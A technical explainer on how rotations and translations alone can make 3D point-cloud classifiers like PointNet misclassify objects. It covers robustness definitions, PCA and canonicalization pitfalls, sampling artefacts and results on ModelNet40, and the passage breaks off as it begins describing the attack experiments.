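# Fooling 3D classifiers with rotations and translations alone

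## What an isometry attack is and which models are meant to resist it

An isometry attack makes a machine-learning model misclassify a three-dimensional object by rotating, shifting or mirroring the whole object without changing its shape. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2020) rotated a traffic cone so that PointNet, a widely used neural network for 3D shapes, mislabelled it. They found the rotation by sampling angles and using only the network's outputs. Rotated cones are common on roads, so they regarded the error as a possible hazard for autonomous vehicles.

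Only a rotation that tips the cone is likely to do this, because a cone turned about its own axis looks almost the same as before. For that reason, *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui, 2027) leaves cones, bottles and vases out of its benchmark.

Many 3D models include a mechanism meant to keep an object's orientation from affecting the output. Some of these mechanisms guarantee, in theory, the same output for every rotation, while others only make it more likely.

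### Point clouds, isometries and rotation matrices

A point cloud is a list of points in space, each given by coordinates (x, y, z), that together trace the shape of an object. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds, and software can also create them by sampling points from the surface of a computer-drawn model. The order of the points in the list doesn't matter.

An isometry is a map f that preserves distances, so ‖f(p) − f(q)‖ = ‖p − q‖ for any two points p and q. In three dimensions, every isometry has the form f(p) = Ap + b, where the vector b is a shift and A is a 3×3 matrix with AᵀA = I, the identity matrix. These matrices form the set O(3), and each has determinant +1 or −1. Those with determinant +1 are the rotations, which form the subset SO(3), and those with determinant −1 involve a reflection, such as the one that turns (x, y, z) into (−x, y, z).

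A rotation by an angle θ about the x-axis has the matrix

$$R_x(\theta)=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0\\0&\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\0&\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{bmatrix}.$$

A cone of height 1 stands on a circular base of radius 0.5 centred at the origin. Its tip is at (0, 0, 1), and one point on its rim is at (0.3, 0.4, 0). For θ = 90° the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so the matrix sends (x, y, z) to (x, −z, y). The tip moves to (0, −1, 0) and the rim point to (0.3, 0, 0.4), so the cone now points sideways. The squared distance between the two points is 0.09 + 0.16 + 1 = 1.25 both before and after the rotation.

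Three such turns, one about each axis, can produce any rotation, written as R = R_x R_y R_z. The three angles are called Euler angles. The order of the turns matters. Turning the example cone by 90° about the vertical z-axis and then by 90° about the x-axis moves its tip to (0, −1, 0), while the opposite order moves it to (1, 0, 0).

Shifts are easy to neutralise by subtracting the centroid, the average of all the points, from every point. If the whole cloud moves by b, the centroid also moves by b, so the subtraction cancels the shift. Most point-cloud classifiers receive centred data, which is why Zhao and colleagues drop b from the problem and search only over A.

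### The attack as a search problem

Write a cloud of m points as a matrix P with one point per row, so that PAᵀ is the cloud after A has acted on every point. Let F(P) be the model's list of class probabilities and C\*(P) the correct class. Zhao and colleagues then state the attack as follows:

$$\text{find } A \text{ with } A^{\top}A=I \quad\text{such that}\quad \arg\max_j F(PA^{\top})_j \neq C^*(P).$$

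The left side of the inequality is the class with the highest probability. The attacker chooses only three angles for a rotation, or two for a reflection in a plane through the origin, whereas a cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates. A black-box attacker has access only to the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also uses its parameters and gradients. The attack success rate is the share of clouds classified correctly before the attack that the model misclassifies afterwards.

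Searching for the most harmful rotation is a stricter test of a model than rotating objects at random. Suppose a model misclassified every object in a test set in a quarter of its orientations. Its average accuracy under random rotation would be 75%, but its worst-case accuracy, which counts an object as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in every orientation, would be zero.

Earlier attacks on point clouds nudged individual points, added new ones, or deleted those that most affected the model's output. These changes have to be small, because displacing enough points changes the object's shape. An isometry can move points any distance because it preserves the shape exactly. In the example above, the tip of the cone moved about 1.41 units, which is more than the cone's height.

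The usual measure of an attack's size, how far the points have moved, is therefore wrong here. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023) propose aligning the two inputs as closely as possible, then measuring the remaining distance. By this measure, a rotated copy is at distance zero from the original, so if a model answers differently on the two, the difference can't be attributed to a large change in the input.

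Earlier work used a similar attack on 2D images. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) searched over rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. This cut accuracy from 99% to 26% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Rotating an image alters it slightly, because the pixels need resampling and the corners fill with black, whereas rotating a point cloud loses nothing beyond rounding.

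### Order and orientation

PointNet has one kind of invariance by design, and it is easy to credit it with more. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, wanted a network that gives the same output for a list of points in any order. Their solution has the form

$$f(\{x_1,\dots,x_n\}) \approx g\big(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_n)\big).$$

Here h is a small network, identical for every point, that turns three coordinates into a long list of features. The function g keeps the largest value of each feature over all the points, a step called max pooling, and passes these values to further layers that choose the class. The largest number in a list does not depend on the list's order, so all n! orderings give the same result. In their tests, the version with max pooling reached 87.1% accuracy, while an ordinary network that received the points in arbitrary order reached 24.2%.

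The architecture has no comparable protection against rotation, because h works on raw coordinates. Suppose one of the features were z, the height of a point. Its maximum would be 1 for the upright cone, whatever the order of the points, but 0.5, the radius of the base, for the cone on its side. The later layers would then receive different numbers, and the architecture does not force them to output the same class.

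### Routes to rotation invariance

Qi and colleagues wanted PointNet's predicted class to stay the same when an object is rotated, so they added a module called the T-Net. This small network takes in the cloud, outputs a 3×3 matrix T(P), and multiplies the coordinates by it before the main network starts. They wrote that the module "attempts to canonicalize the data", meaning to bring every object to a common pose. For that to work under a rotation R, the T-Net would have to satisfy T(PRᵀ) = R T(P), since only then does the product PRᵀ T(PRᵀ) reduce to P T(P). The design does not enforce this condition, so the T-Net has to learn it from examples, and the original training rotated objects only about the vertical axis. The module raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, which is a useful gain on upright objects but little evidence of how well it handles tipped ones.

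The most common remedy is rotation augmentation, which means training the model on randomly rotated copies of each object under the same label. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025), Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues trained a transformer on objects in their usual pose and obtained 16.9% accuracy on randomly rotated test objects. Adding rotated copies to the training data raised accuracy to 62.4%. But augmentation lowers the average error over the rotations sampled in training and doesn't guarantee a correct answer at any particular orientation. Chowdhury and colleagues use a variant that adds a penalty whenever a rotated copy gets a different internal representation from the original, which encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it either.

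Canonicalization uses a fixed rule to turn each object to a standard pose before the model receives it. *LexiCan* (Sanchez, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) defines such a rule C by two conditions. For a point cloud P, C(g·P) must equal C(P) for every combination g of a rotation and a reordering of the points, and C(P) must itself be a rotated and reordered copy of P, so that no shape information is lost. Any model that receives its input through such a rule is invariant to these changes, whatever its architecture. The classic choice, principal component analysis (PCA), aligns the object with the directions in which its points spread most, but each of these axes can point either way, which leaves the standard pose ambiguous.

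Another option is to withhold the coordinates and give the network only quantities that rotation cannot change, such as distances, angles and dot products. The proof takes one line, as Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning*:

$$\langle Ru, Rv\rangle = u^{\top}R^{\top}Rv = u^{\top}v = \langle u, v\rangle.$$

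RIConv and its successors belong to this family and compute their features relative to local reference axes on the object. This guarantees invariance if no raw coordinate reaches the network by another path.

Equivariant layers keep directional information and control how it changes under rotation. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. In Vector Neurons, each neuron holds a 3D vector instead of a single number. If V is a matrix with one such vector per row, a layer can mix the rows through a matrix of weights W. Rotating first and then mixing gives W(VRᵀ), which equals (WV)Rᵀ, the result of mixing first and then rotating. The nonlinear steps must also be designed to be equivariant. At the end, the network takes lengths or dot products of its vectors, which rotation leaves unchanged, so the class scores don't depend on orientation.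 *Learning SO(3) Equivariant Representations with Spherical CNNs* (Esteves, Allen-Blanchette and colleagues, 2017) takes the same approach with functions on a sphere and averages over the whole sphere in the last step.

Canonicalization, invariant features and equivariant layers can each yield an exactly invariant model, whose design guarantees invariance in exact arithmetic. PointNet, with or without its T-Net, is an unconstrained model, which has no built-in rotational symmetry and must learn that symmetry from data.

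### ModelNet40 and its three protocols

Most of the evidence on classifiers comes from ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories such as chairs, lamps and aeroplanes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers typically sample about a thousand points from the surface of each object and scale the resulting point cloud to fit inside a sphere of radius 1.

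The objects stand upright, and *Discrete Rotation Equivariance for Point Cloud Recognition* (2019) notes that the direction of gravity is known for all of them and that most also face the same way within their category. To measure how strong this regularity is, Lawrence and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish original objects from randomly rotated ones. It was right about 94% of the time, whereas no classifier could beat 50% if the dataset had no preferred orientation. A model trained on such data can score well on the ordinary test set even if its training data included no chairs lying on their backs.

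To expose this, researchers report accuracy under three combinations of training and test rotations, where z means random rotation about the vertical axis and SO(3) means random rotation in any direction. In z/z, objects stay upright in both training and testing. In z/SO(3), the model is trained on upright objects and tested on arbitrary orientations, and in SO(3)/SO(3) it is trained and tested on arbitrary orientations. Esteves and colleagues used all three in 2017, and *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026) still does, using z/SO(3) to measure how well a model generalises to orientations absent from its training.

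The table gives accuracies in per cent. The RIConv row comes from *Unified Fourier-based Kernel and Nonlinearity Design for Equivariant Networks on Homogeneous Spaces* (2022). The other rows come from Hu and colleagues, whose own model is DiPVNet. DGCNN is an unconstrained network that links each point to its neighbours, and VN-DGCNN is its Vector Neurons version.

| Model | Route to invariance | z/z | z/SO(3) | SO(3)/SO(3) |
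|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | learned alignment | 85.9 | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| DGCNN | none built in | 92.2 | 20.6 | 81.1 |
| RIConv | invariant features | 86.5 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| VN-DGCNN | equivariant layers | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| DiPVNet | equivariant layers and dot products | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

The middle column separates the two kinds of model. Exact figures vary between evaluations (Esteves and colleagues measured 14.7% for PointNet under z/SO(3)), but the collapse appears in all of them. When a model trained on upright objects already fails on four out of five random rotations, an attacker hardly needs to search, and a high attack success rate adds little to what the protocol has shown. The 74.7% and 81.1% in the last column are less informative, because they are averages over random rotations and don't show how many objects the model misclassifies in at least one orientation.

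### When the answer should change with pose

A changed answer is an error only if the right answer stayed the same. For many tasks it does. Schuchardt and colleagues point out that a molecule turned by 180° is the same molecule, so its energy cannot depend on its orientation. They also give the standard counterexample of handwritten digits, where a notion of similarity that ignores rotation would treat 6 and 9 as the same, although it suits outlining cell nuclei in microscope images.

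The digits 6 and 9 are a less clear example than they seem. Lawrence and colleagues treat them as distinct shapes that look similar when rotated, because classifiers can tell most handwritten ones apart in any orientation. On this view, pose is a very helpful clue to the label but does not determine it. Pose matters in a similar but milder way in ModelNet40. The transformer scored 78.1% on upright objects after ordinary training but only 62.0% on them after training with rotations, plausibly because it could no longer use orientation as a clue. A designer who knows that objects will always be upright may reasonably prefer the model trained without rotations. For a question such as "has this cone fallen over?", the correct answer itself changes with the rotation, so an invariant model could not give it.

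Some outputs should rotate with the input. The forces on a molecule's atoms are vectors, so if the molecule rotates, they must rotate with it. To test a model f that predicts such outputs, one rotates the input x by a rotation g, undoes the rotation on the output, and compares the result with the original prediction. Schuchardt and colleagues write this comparison as the distance between f(x) and g⁻¹·f(g·x), which is the model's rotational error.

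Reflections need separate treatment because no rotation turns a left-handed object into a right-handed one. A mirrored chair is still a chair, but a mirrored molecule can be a different substance from the original. It has the same energy but can have different effects in the body, where it meets other molecules that are themselves left- or right-handed. Distances and dot products cannot distinguish a molecule from its mirror image, since the proof above uses only RᵀR = I, which also holds for reflections. A model that must tell them apart needs a quantity that changes sign under reflection, such as the triple product u·(v×w) of three vectors. Sanchez and colleagues therefore supply two versions of their canonicalization, one for SO(3) and one for O(3). The SO(3) version can give an object and its mirror image different standard forms, so a model can label them differently and still be invariant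 to rotations.

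## Theory: how invariance is lost between the design and the running model

An isometry attack can succeed for two reasons. Some models, such as PointNet, are not rotation invariant. Others are invariant in exact arithmetic, but the program that runs them has to round numbers, break ties and choose between equally good poses, and each of these steps can depend on the object's orientation. Distinguishing these cases requires a definition of robustness that separates rotation from change of shape.

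### Robustness for a task with symmetries

A prediction is usually called robust if it stays nearly the same for every input within a small distance ε of the original. But a half-turn can move a point by the diameter of the unit sphere, so an ε large enough to cover every rotated copy of a chair would also cover every lamp.

Schuchardt and colleagues call the distance that remains after alignment the action-induced distance:

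$$\hat d(x,x')=\min_{g}\, d(x,\,g\cdot x').$$

Here d is an ordinary distance and g ranges over the symmetries of the task. For point clouds these are the rotations, shifts and reorderings, plus reflections if a mirror image should get the same answer. They prove that this is the largest distance that never exceeds d and has the same value for all rotated copies of x′.

The inputs within ε of x by this measure are the ones that result from perturbing x by at most ε and then applying any g whatever. A prediction is robust if none of them changes it by more than δ:

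$$\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\;\max_{g}\; d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),\;g^{-1}\cdot f(g\cdot x')\big)\;\le\;\delta.$$

A class label doesn't turn with the object, so for a classifier with δ = 0 the condition is simply that f(g·x′) equals f(x).

An isometry attack is the case ε = 0, where the perturbed input x′ equals x and the attacker can choose only g. A single rotation that changes the class disproves robustness at ε = 0, and therefore at every larger ε.

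The definition depends on the symmetries of the task, so it applies to unconstrained models too. For an equivariant model, g⁻¹·f(g·x′) equals f(x′), so g drops out and only the ordinary question about small perturbations remains. Schuchardt and colleagues build their certificates on this simplification, which requires the function the computer actually evaluates to be equivariant. They warn that artefacts such as image interpolation can destroy an equivariance that a model has in principle.

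### Average error and the worst orientation

Rotation augmentation lowers a model's average error, whereas the definition allows no error at any orientation. The gap between the two can be extreme.

Suppose a model misclassifies an object only in orientations within 10° of one pose. The rotations within an angle θ of a given rotation make up a fraction (θ − sin θ)/π of SO(3), with θ in radians. For 10° this is about 0.00028, or one orientation in 3,550, so the model's average accuracy on the object is 99.97% even though its worst-case accuracy is zero.

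Training can easily miss a region of that size. In one control experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained models on randomly rotated, noisy and partly hidden copies of each object. Their settings imply about 1,600 random orientations per object over the whole run. The chance that none of these falls in the bad region is about 64%.

Networks interpolate, so they can correctly classify an orientation that was missing from training. With 1,600 sampled orientations, the nearest one is typically within 10° or 15° of any given orientation, and a smooth network often gives the same class at both. A guarantee would need a proven limit on how fast the scores can change between samples, which certificates try to supply. The attacker also rotates new objects, which training did not cover at any orientation.

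Continuity links the two measures weakly. If a continuous network is clearly wrong at one orientation, it is also wrong in some neighbourhood of that orientation, so its average error cannot be zero. But the neighbourhood can be arbitrarily small, so no test with random rotations can rule one out.

### PCA and the four standard poses

PCA is a good place to see a correct proof sitting next to a program that fails. The method subtracts the centroid p̄ from every point and computes the covariance matrix

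$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (p_i-\bar p)(p_i-\bar p)^{\top},$$

which records how widely the points spread in each direction. It then finds the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions u for which Σu = λu, where the eigenvalue λ is the spread along u. Sorted from the largest spread to the smallest, the three eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix U, and the new coordinates of a point p are Uᵀ(p − p̄).

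Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Endowing Deep 3D Models with Rotation Invariance Based on Principal Component Analysis*, gave the argument for invariance. If R rotates the cloud, the covariance becomes RΣRᵀ and its eigenvectors become the columns of RU. The new coordinates are then

$$(RU)^{\top}R(p-\bar p)=U^{\top}R^{\top}R(p-\bar p)=U^{\top}(p-\bar p),$$

the same as before.

The argument assumes that the program returns RU for the rotated cloud, but it may not, because if u satisfies Σu = λu, so does −u. Three axes with two directions each give eight possible matrices. Four include a reflection, and the other four are proper rotations that differ from one another by half-turns about the axes. Luo and Gao (2024) show in *A General Framework for Rotation Invariant Point Cloud Analysis* that these four cannot be reduced further. They also point out that the standard eigenvector routines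 in PyTorch and NumPy return only one of the possible matrices, and that which one they return varies with the input's rotation.

A pure rotation of a chair can make the "standard" pose come out upside down. If the classifier behind the PCA step is unconstrained and recognizes only one of the four poses, the attack becomes easier because there are only four cases to try. If all four poses were equally likely, random rotations would produce all of them after about eight attempts on average.

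Fixing the signs by a rule about coordinates doesn't help. Suppose the program always makes the first coordinate of an axis positive, and an object's long axis points in the direction (0.017, 1.000), at 89° to the x-axis. Turning the object by 2° moves this axis to (−0.017, 1.000), and the rule flips it to (0.017, −1.000), which turns the standard pose by 180°.

The rule has to use the shape instead. *Robust Point Cloud Reinforcement Learning via PCA-Based Canonicalization*, a 2025 paper on robot control, scores how lopsided the points are along each axis and uses the score to choose the axis's sign. The paper proves that the resulting pose is the same for every rotation and shift, under conditions that real point clouds are expected to meet. A simple score of this kind is the sum of the cubes of the points' coordinates along the axis, which is positive if the longer tail lies on the positive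 side. Where the score is zero, rounding decides the sign. That is harmless if the object looks the same after a half-turn, but shapes without that symmetry can also have a score of zero.

Another remedy is to use all the poses. Xiao and colleagues pass eight versions of the object through one shared network and average the results after an attention step. Luo and Gao do something similar with the four versions that are proper rotations. Rotating the object can change only the order of these four, so combining them in a way that ignores order removes the effect of the rotation. With PointNet++, the successor to PointNet, their method scored 90.3% under all three test protocols, compared with 18.4% for the plain network under z/SO(3), but it needs about four times the memory.

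*Local-consistent Transformation Learning for Rotation-invariant Point Cloud Analysis* (2024) says that PCA's ambiguities are still difficult to remove completely, so methods that blend several poses need extensive augmentation to become approximately invariant. The four-pose argument is sound, but only if the three eigenvalues are all different.

### Axes of nearly equal length

Compare two covariance matrices, written in two dimensions for simplicity:

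$$\begin{bmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1.00\end{bmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{bmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1.00\end{bmatrix}.$$

The eigenvectors of the first matrix lie along the coordinate axes. For a matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the eigenvectors are rotated from those axes by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c). In the second matrix, tan 2θ = 0.02/0.01 = 2, so a change of 0.01 in the covariance turns the standard pose by about 32°. If the diagonal entries had been 2 and 1, the same change would have turned it by only about 0.6°.

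The second matrix has eigenvalues of about 1.016 and 0.994. Rotation leaves eigenvalues unchanged, so the second matrix must come from an object with a different shape, not from a rotation of the first. In exact arithmetic, the axes rotate with the object as long as the eigenvalues differ, however close they are. The instability arises when ε > 0. Chowdhury and colleagues observed both effects when they aligned test objects by PCA. Accuracy stayed within 0.020 of its unrotated value at every angle they tried, but noise in the points became more harmful to most ordinary networks.

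The proof of invariance does not apply when eigenvalues are equal. Xiao and colleagues give the example of three crossed lines of the same length at right angles. The spread is the same in every direction, so any set of perpendicular axes satisfies the equation. The program still returns one set, and rounding errors determine which. A rotated copy has different rounding errors and can get different axes.

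An error of size e in the covariance turns the axes by roughly e divided by the gap between the eigenvalues, in radians. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has errors of about 10⁻⁷ for numbers near 1. With a gap of 0.01, the axes move by a negligible 10⁻⁵ radians, but with a gap of 10⁻⁷ they can point almost anywhere. Sanchez and colleagues came across this effect when they slowly deformed a methane molecule, which is highly symmetric, and counted 5,301 jumps in its PCA pose on one Intel processor and 5,680 on another.

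### Why no rule can avoid every jump

*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that any rule for choosing a standard pose must jump for some inputs once the point cloud has enough points. For clouds of n points in d dimensions, with d at least 2, no continuous canonicalization exists under rotations if n ≥ d, or under rotations and reflections if n > d. In three dimensions, three points are enough to rule it out for SO(3) and four for O(3).

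Their example is a rule in the plane that turns the cloud until its first point lies on the positive x-axis. If the first point is at (0.001, 0), the cloud stays as it is. If that point moves by 0.002 to (−0.001, 0), the rule turns the whole cloud by 180°. If the point is at the origin, the rule is undefined. The rule could use the second point whenever the first is too close to the origin, but the switch would cause another jump.

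The reason is topological, and Dym and colleagues first explain it with whole numbers. Suppose two numbers are equivalent if they differ by a whole number, and we want to pick one representative from each family of equivalent numbers. The obvious choice is the fractional part, which climbs from 0 to 0.999… and then jumps back to 0. To avoid the jump, the representative would have to rise by 1 as the number itself rises by 1. But the number is then back in its original family, which already has a different representative. Rotations contain the same kind of loop, and Dym and colleagues use algebraic topology to show that no continuous choice of pose exists.

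Averaging a model over several poses does not by itself fix this. They prove that, in the plane, no finite set of equally weighted poses preserves continuity in general, and they conjecture the same for higher dimensions. Their solution is to weight the poses unequally, so that a pose's weight falls to zero as the pose becomes ill-defined. In the example above, the weight of the pose based on the first point would fall to zero as that point approached the centre. For rotations in three dimensions, this method uses up to n(n − 1) poses for a cloud of n points, which is more than a million for 1,024 points.

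The theorem covers only clouds whose points come in a fixed order, and Dym and colleagues leave open whether a continuous canonicalization exists for unordered ones. More importantly, it doesn't imply that an isometry attack must succeed, because a canonicalization can give two slightly different shapes very different poses and still give every rotated copy of each shape exactly the same pose.

Floating-point arithmetic makes this distinction less clear. A program that rotates a cloud also rounds its coordinates, which changes the shape by roughly one part in ten million. This has no visible effect on most shapes. But a shape that lies exactly at a jump, as symmetric shapes often do, can land on one side of it in one orientation and on the other side in another. A weakness at tiny ε > 0 then appears as a failure under what looks like a pure rotation.

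### LexiCan and the gap between proof and program

Sanchez and colleagues designed LexiCan with this problem in mind. After centring the cloud, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It finds the point farthest from the centre and turns the cloud so that this point lies on the positive z-axis. If several points tie, it keeps those with the rarest label, such as the rarest chemical element in a molecule.
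2. It goes round the axis and lists each remaining point's label, distance from the axis, height, and angle to the next point. The list is circular, like beads on a ring.
3. It reads the ring from every possible starting bead, keeps the reading that would come first in a dictionary, and turns the cloud about the z-axis until the first bead of that reading lies above the positive y-axis.
4. If more than one point still qualifies for the z-axis, it repeats the procedure for each and keeps the result that comes first in the same dictionary order.

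The proof of invariance holds because every comparison uses lengths, angles, heights and labels that don't depend on the original orientation. To limit the effect of rounding errors, the program treats two values as tied if they differ by less than a set tolerance, which for lengths is normally a thousandth of the cloud's radius.

The experiments compare LexiCan with plain PCA and ASUN (Asymmetric Unit Normalization), an earlier method that detects an object's symmetries, extracts the part that the symmetries repeat, and uses that part to align the object. QM9 is a large collection of small organic molecules, and QM-sym is a collection of symmetric ones. The table lists failures under rotation separately from jumps under small changes of shape.

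| Test | PCA | ASUN | LexiCan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test clouds whose rotated copies got different poses | 18 of 18 | 6 of 17 | 0 of 18 |
| Mean pose error after rotation, QM9 molecules that are not flat (Å) | 0.89 | 0.038 | 0.0000018 |
| QM-sym molecules with an error above 0.1 Å after rotation | 99.9% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Shape changes of size 10⁻⁸ that caused a jump, QM-sym | 17.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
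| Shape changes of size 10⁻² that caused a jump, QM-sym | 54.3% | 78.6% | 52.2% |

The errors in the second row are the average distance atoms would have to move to turn one "standard" pose into the other. A single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long, so 0.89 Å is a large error and 0.0000018 Å is close to rounding error.

PCA without a rule for choosing the signs of its axes failed on all 18 clouds. Equal eigenvalues are a very unlikely explanation for two of them, which were random points with no symmetry, so the sign ambiguity alone is probably enough to cause the failure. The result is therefore weak evidence about versions of PCA that fix the signs by shape or combine all four poses.

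ASUN's failure is more instructive because the method is an explicit construction with theory behind it. Sanchez and colleagues found that its implementation gave different orientations to rotated copies of the same cloud, and the differences were too large to be explained by numerical error. It also stopped with an error on one test cloud, an octahedron with two of its corners labelled differently, so its total is 17.

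LexiCan handles rotation very well, but its poses can jump when the shape changes, as the theorem would lead one to expect. With shape changes of size 10⁻², they jumped about as often as PCA's. When the researchers twisted a hydrogen peroxide molecule through a symmetric position, LexiCan's pose jumped 24 times over twelve rotated copies and PCA's only 3 times, although PCA's largest jump was bigger. The researchers prove that LexiCan is continuous around almost every cloud, but symmetric molecules are among the exceptions, and the proof leaves out floating-point rounding.

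LexiCan may also be unreliable on scanned objects. The whole pose depends on the farthest point, so one stray point from a laser scanner could turn the object to a completely different orientation. This concern comes from reasoning about the algorithm, since the tests of pose stability used molecules and constructed point clouds, not scans.

### Sampling, grids and neighbours

Many networks first thin out the point cloud, then group the remaining points with their neighbours. If the thinning step selects different points when the cloud is rotated or translated, invariant features computed afterwards don't make the network invariant.

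**Farthest-point sampling** begins with one point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen. It uses only distances, so a rotation doesn't change the selection as long as the starting point stays the same. Starting from the first point in the list meets this condition, because rotation alone doesn't reorder the list. If a program started from the lowest point or the one with the largest x-coordinate, the selection would depend on the object's orientation.

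A random start causes a subtler problem, because the model's output can change between two runs on the same unrotated cloud. A tester who runs the model once before a rotation and once after could wrongly blame the rotation for such a change. Qi and colleagues found that random starts in PointNet++ gave a standard deviation of 0.17% in accuracy on ModelNet40, or about four of the 2,468 test objects. The number of objects whose class changed could be higher, because new errors and corrected ones cancel out in the accuracy figure. An attacker who can query the model repeatedly gets a new random start with each query.

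*3D-Rotation-Equivariant Quaternion Neural Networks* (2019) removes the dependence by always starting from the centroid, which turns with the object. The same paper notes that the usual way of grouping neighbours within a radius also depends on the order of the points. Both this grouping and starting from the first point in the list affect reordered clouds but not rotated ones.

**Voxel grids** cause a more serious loss of invariance. *FKAConv* (2020) describes a fast sampling method that divides space into cubes, keeps one point from each occupied cube, and repeats the process with smaller cubes until it has enough points. The cubes don't rotate with the object, so a rotation can change which points are kept. For example, in a 2D grid with square cells of side 1, the points (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.9) share a cell, so the method would keep one of them. After a 30° rotation about the origin,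 they lie at about (−0.36, 0.83) and (0.33, 1.23), in different cells, so the method would keep both.

Rotation can also change the size of the cubes, which FKAConv sets in proportion to the diagonal of the cloud's bounding box. If the box is aligned with the coordinate axes, the bounding box of a cube-shaped object of side 1 has a diagonal of √3 ≈ 1.73 when the object's edges are parallel to the axes, and √5 ≈ 2.24 after a 45° turn about the vertical. The turn makes FKAConv's cubes 29% larger.

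No experiment has separately measured how often this changes a prediction, and the nearest evidence is indirect. Spherical networks are equivariant in theory, but in Luo and Gao's comparison, the accuracy of one that takes voxels as input falls from 88.9% under z/z to 76.9% under z/SO(3). RIConv, which works on the points directly, loses only 0.1 percentage points. The voxel grid is a likely cause of the larger drop, though the two networks differ in many other ways.

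Other samplers can lose rotation invariance in similar ways. *Rethinking Rotation Invariance with Point Cloud Registration* (2023) compared four samplers on ModelNet40. Random sampling gave an overall accuracy of 89.7%, 1.3 points below farthest-point sampling. A method that favours sparse regions did about as well as farthest-point sampling, although the paper describes it as not strictly invariant to rotation. These accuracies don't show how many objects changed class when rotated.

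**Neighbour ties** are so far only a theoretical concern. *Rotation-Invariant Point Convolution With Multiple Equivariant Alignments* (2020) proves that its network is invariant, partly because it defines neighbourhoods by radius and rotation preserves distances. But computed distances are slightly inexact, so a point almost exactly on the boundary can be inside the radius in one orientation and outside it in another.

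A rough estimate suggests that this is rare. A cloud of 1,024 points has about 524,000 pairs. If their distances were spread evenly between 0 and 2, about one cloud in twenty would contain a pair whose distance is within 10⁻⁷ of a given radius. Even then, only one point enters or leaves a neighbourhood, which usually doesn't change the max-pooled output. Regular shapes are more vulnerable, because many of their distances are exactly equal. For example, all eight corners of a cube are equally far from its centre, so if farthest-point sampling starts from the centroid, rounding errors determine which corner it picks.

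For the smooth parts of a network, rounding matters even less. An input error of 10⁻⁷ normally produces a similarly small error in the class scores, which changes the predicted class only if the top two scores are almost equal. Rounding can have a large effect only through a step that makes a discrete choice, such as sorting, choosing a sign or assigning a point to a grid cell.

### Shifts and the limits of centring

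Unlike rotations, shifts have a continuous canonicalization. Centring is one, and subtracting the first point from all the others is another, as Dym and colleagues note. In exact arithmetic, either is enough to make a model invariant to shifts.

In a computer, the order of operations matters because results are rounded. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 524,288 (2¹⁹) and 1,048,576 (2²⁰), representable numbers are 0.0625 (2⁻⁴) apart. If a point cloud that fits in a box of side 1 is moved by 1,000,000 units along each axis, a coordinate of 0.30 becomes 1,000,000.30, which the computer stores as 1,000,000.3125. Each coordinate can then take only 17 different values, so a smooth surface is reduced to coarse steps.

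Subtracting the centroid afterwards brings the cloud back to the origin but cannot restore the lost digits. The centroid may also be wrong, because a program that simply adds up 1,024 such coordinates reaches a total of about a billion, where neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 64 apart.

When a cloud is shifted to coordinates near one million in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can move points by up to 0.03 units in each coordinate, so the action-induced distance between the original and shifted clouds is no longer zero. If the model's answer then changes, it has not strictly failed under an isometry, but a tester will see only that the object moved and the answer changed. Coordinates this large occur in practice because national mapping grids often give positions in metres from a distant origin. The remedy is to centre the cloud in 64-bit arithmetic, where the step near one million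 is about 10⁻¹⁰, and then convert it to 32 bits.

Centring also fails if it comes after a voxel grid has discarded points. A grid with a fixed origin divides a cloud differently if the cloud shifts by half a cell, and centring the remaining points doesn't restore the ones the grid discarded.

Centring cancels a shift only if everything in the input moves together. Suppose an object supplies a fifth of the points in a scan and the floor and walls supply the rest. If the object moves by 1 metre, the centroid moves by 0.2 metres, so the object still shifts by 0.8 metres in the centred data. This movement is not an isometry of the input, because the distances between the object and the walls have changed. A model has to separate the object from its surroundings before centring can cancel the object's movement.

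## Attack experiments on classifiers trained with upright objects

Zhao and colleagues published the best-known isometry attacks in 2020 at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. They tested the attacks on four networks that had no built-in rotation invariance and had trained only on upright objects. The attacks don't rely on rounding errors, ambiguous axes or voxel grids. One, TSI, only rotates the object. The other, CTRI, starts with a rotation and can then stretch, squeeze or shear the object. The paper reports a success rate above 95% at angles too small to notice, but nearly all of that success comes from CTRI rather than the rotation-only TSI.

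### The four networks and their training

Zhao and colleagues attacked PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and RS-CNN, the last of which learns from the geometric relations between neighbouring points. They retrained each network on ModelNet40 and on a 16-class part of ShapeNet, another collection of 3D models, using 2,048 points per object. During training they varied each object's size and position, jittered its points slightly, and rotated it by a random angle about the vertical axis only, so it stayed upright. The retrained networks came within 3% of the best published accuracies, so poor training alone does not explain the attacks' success.

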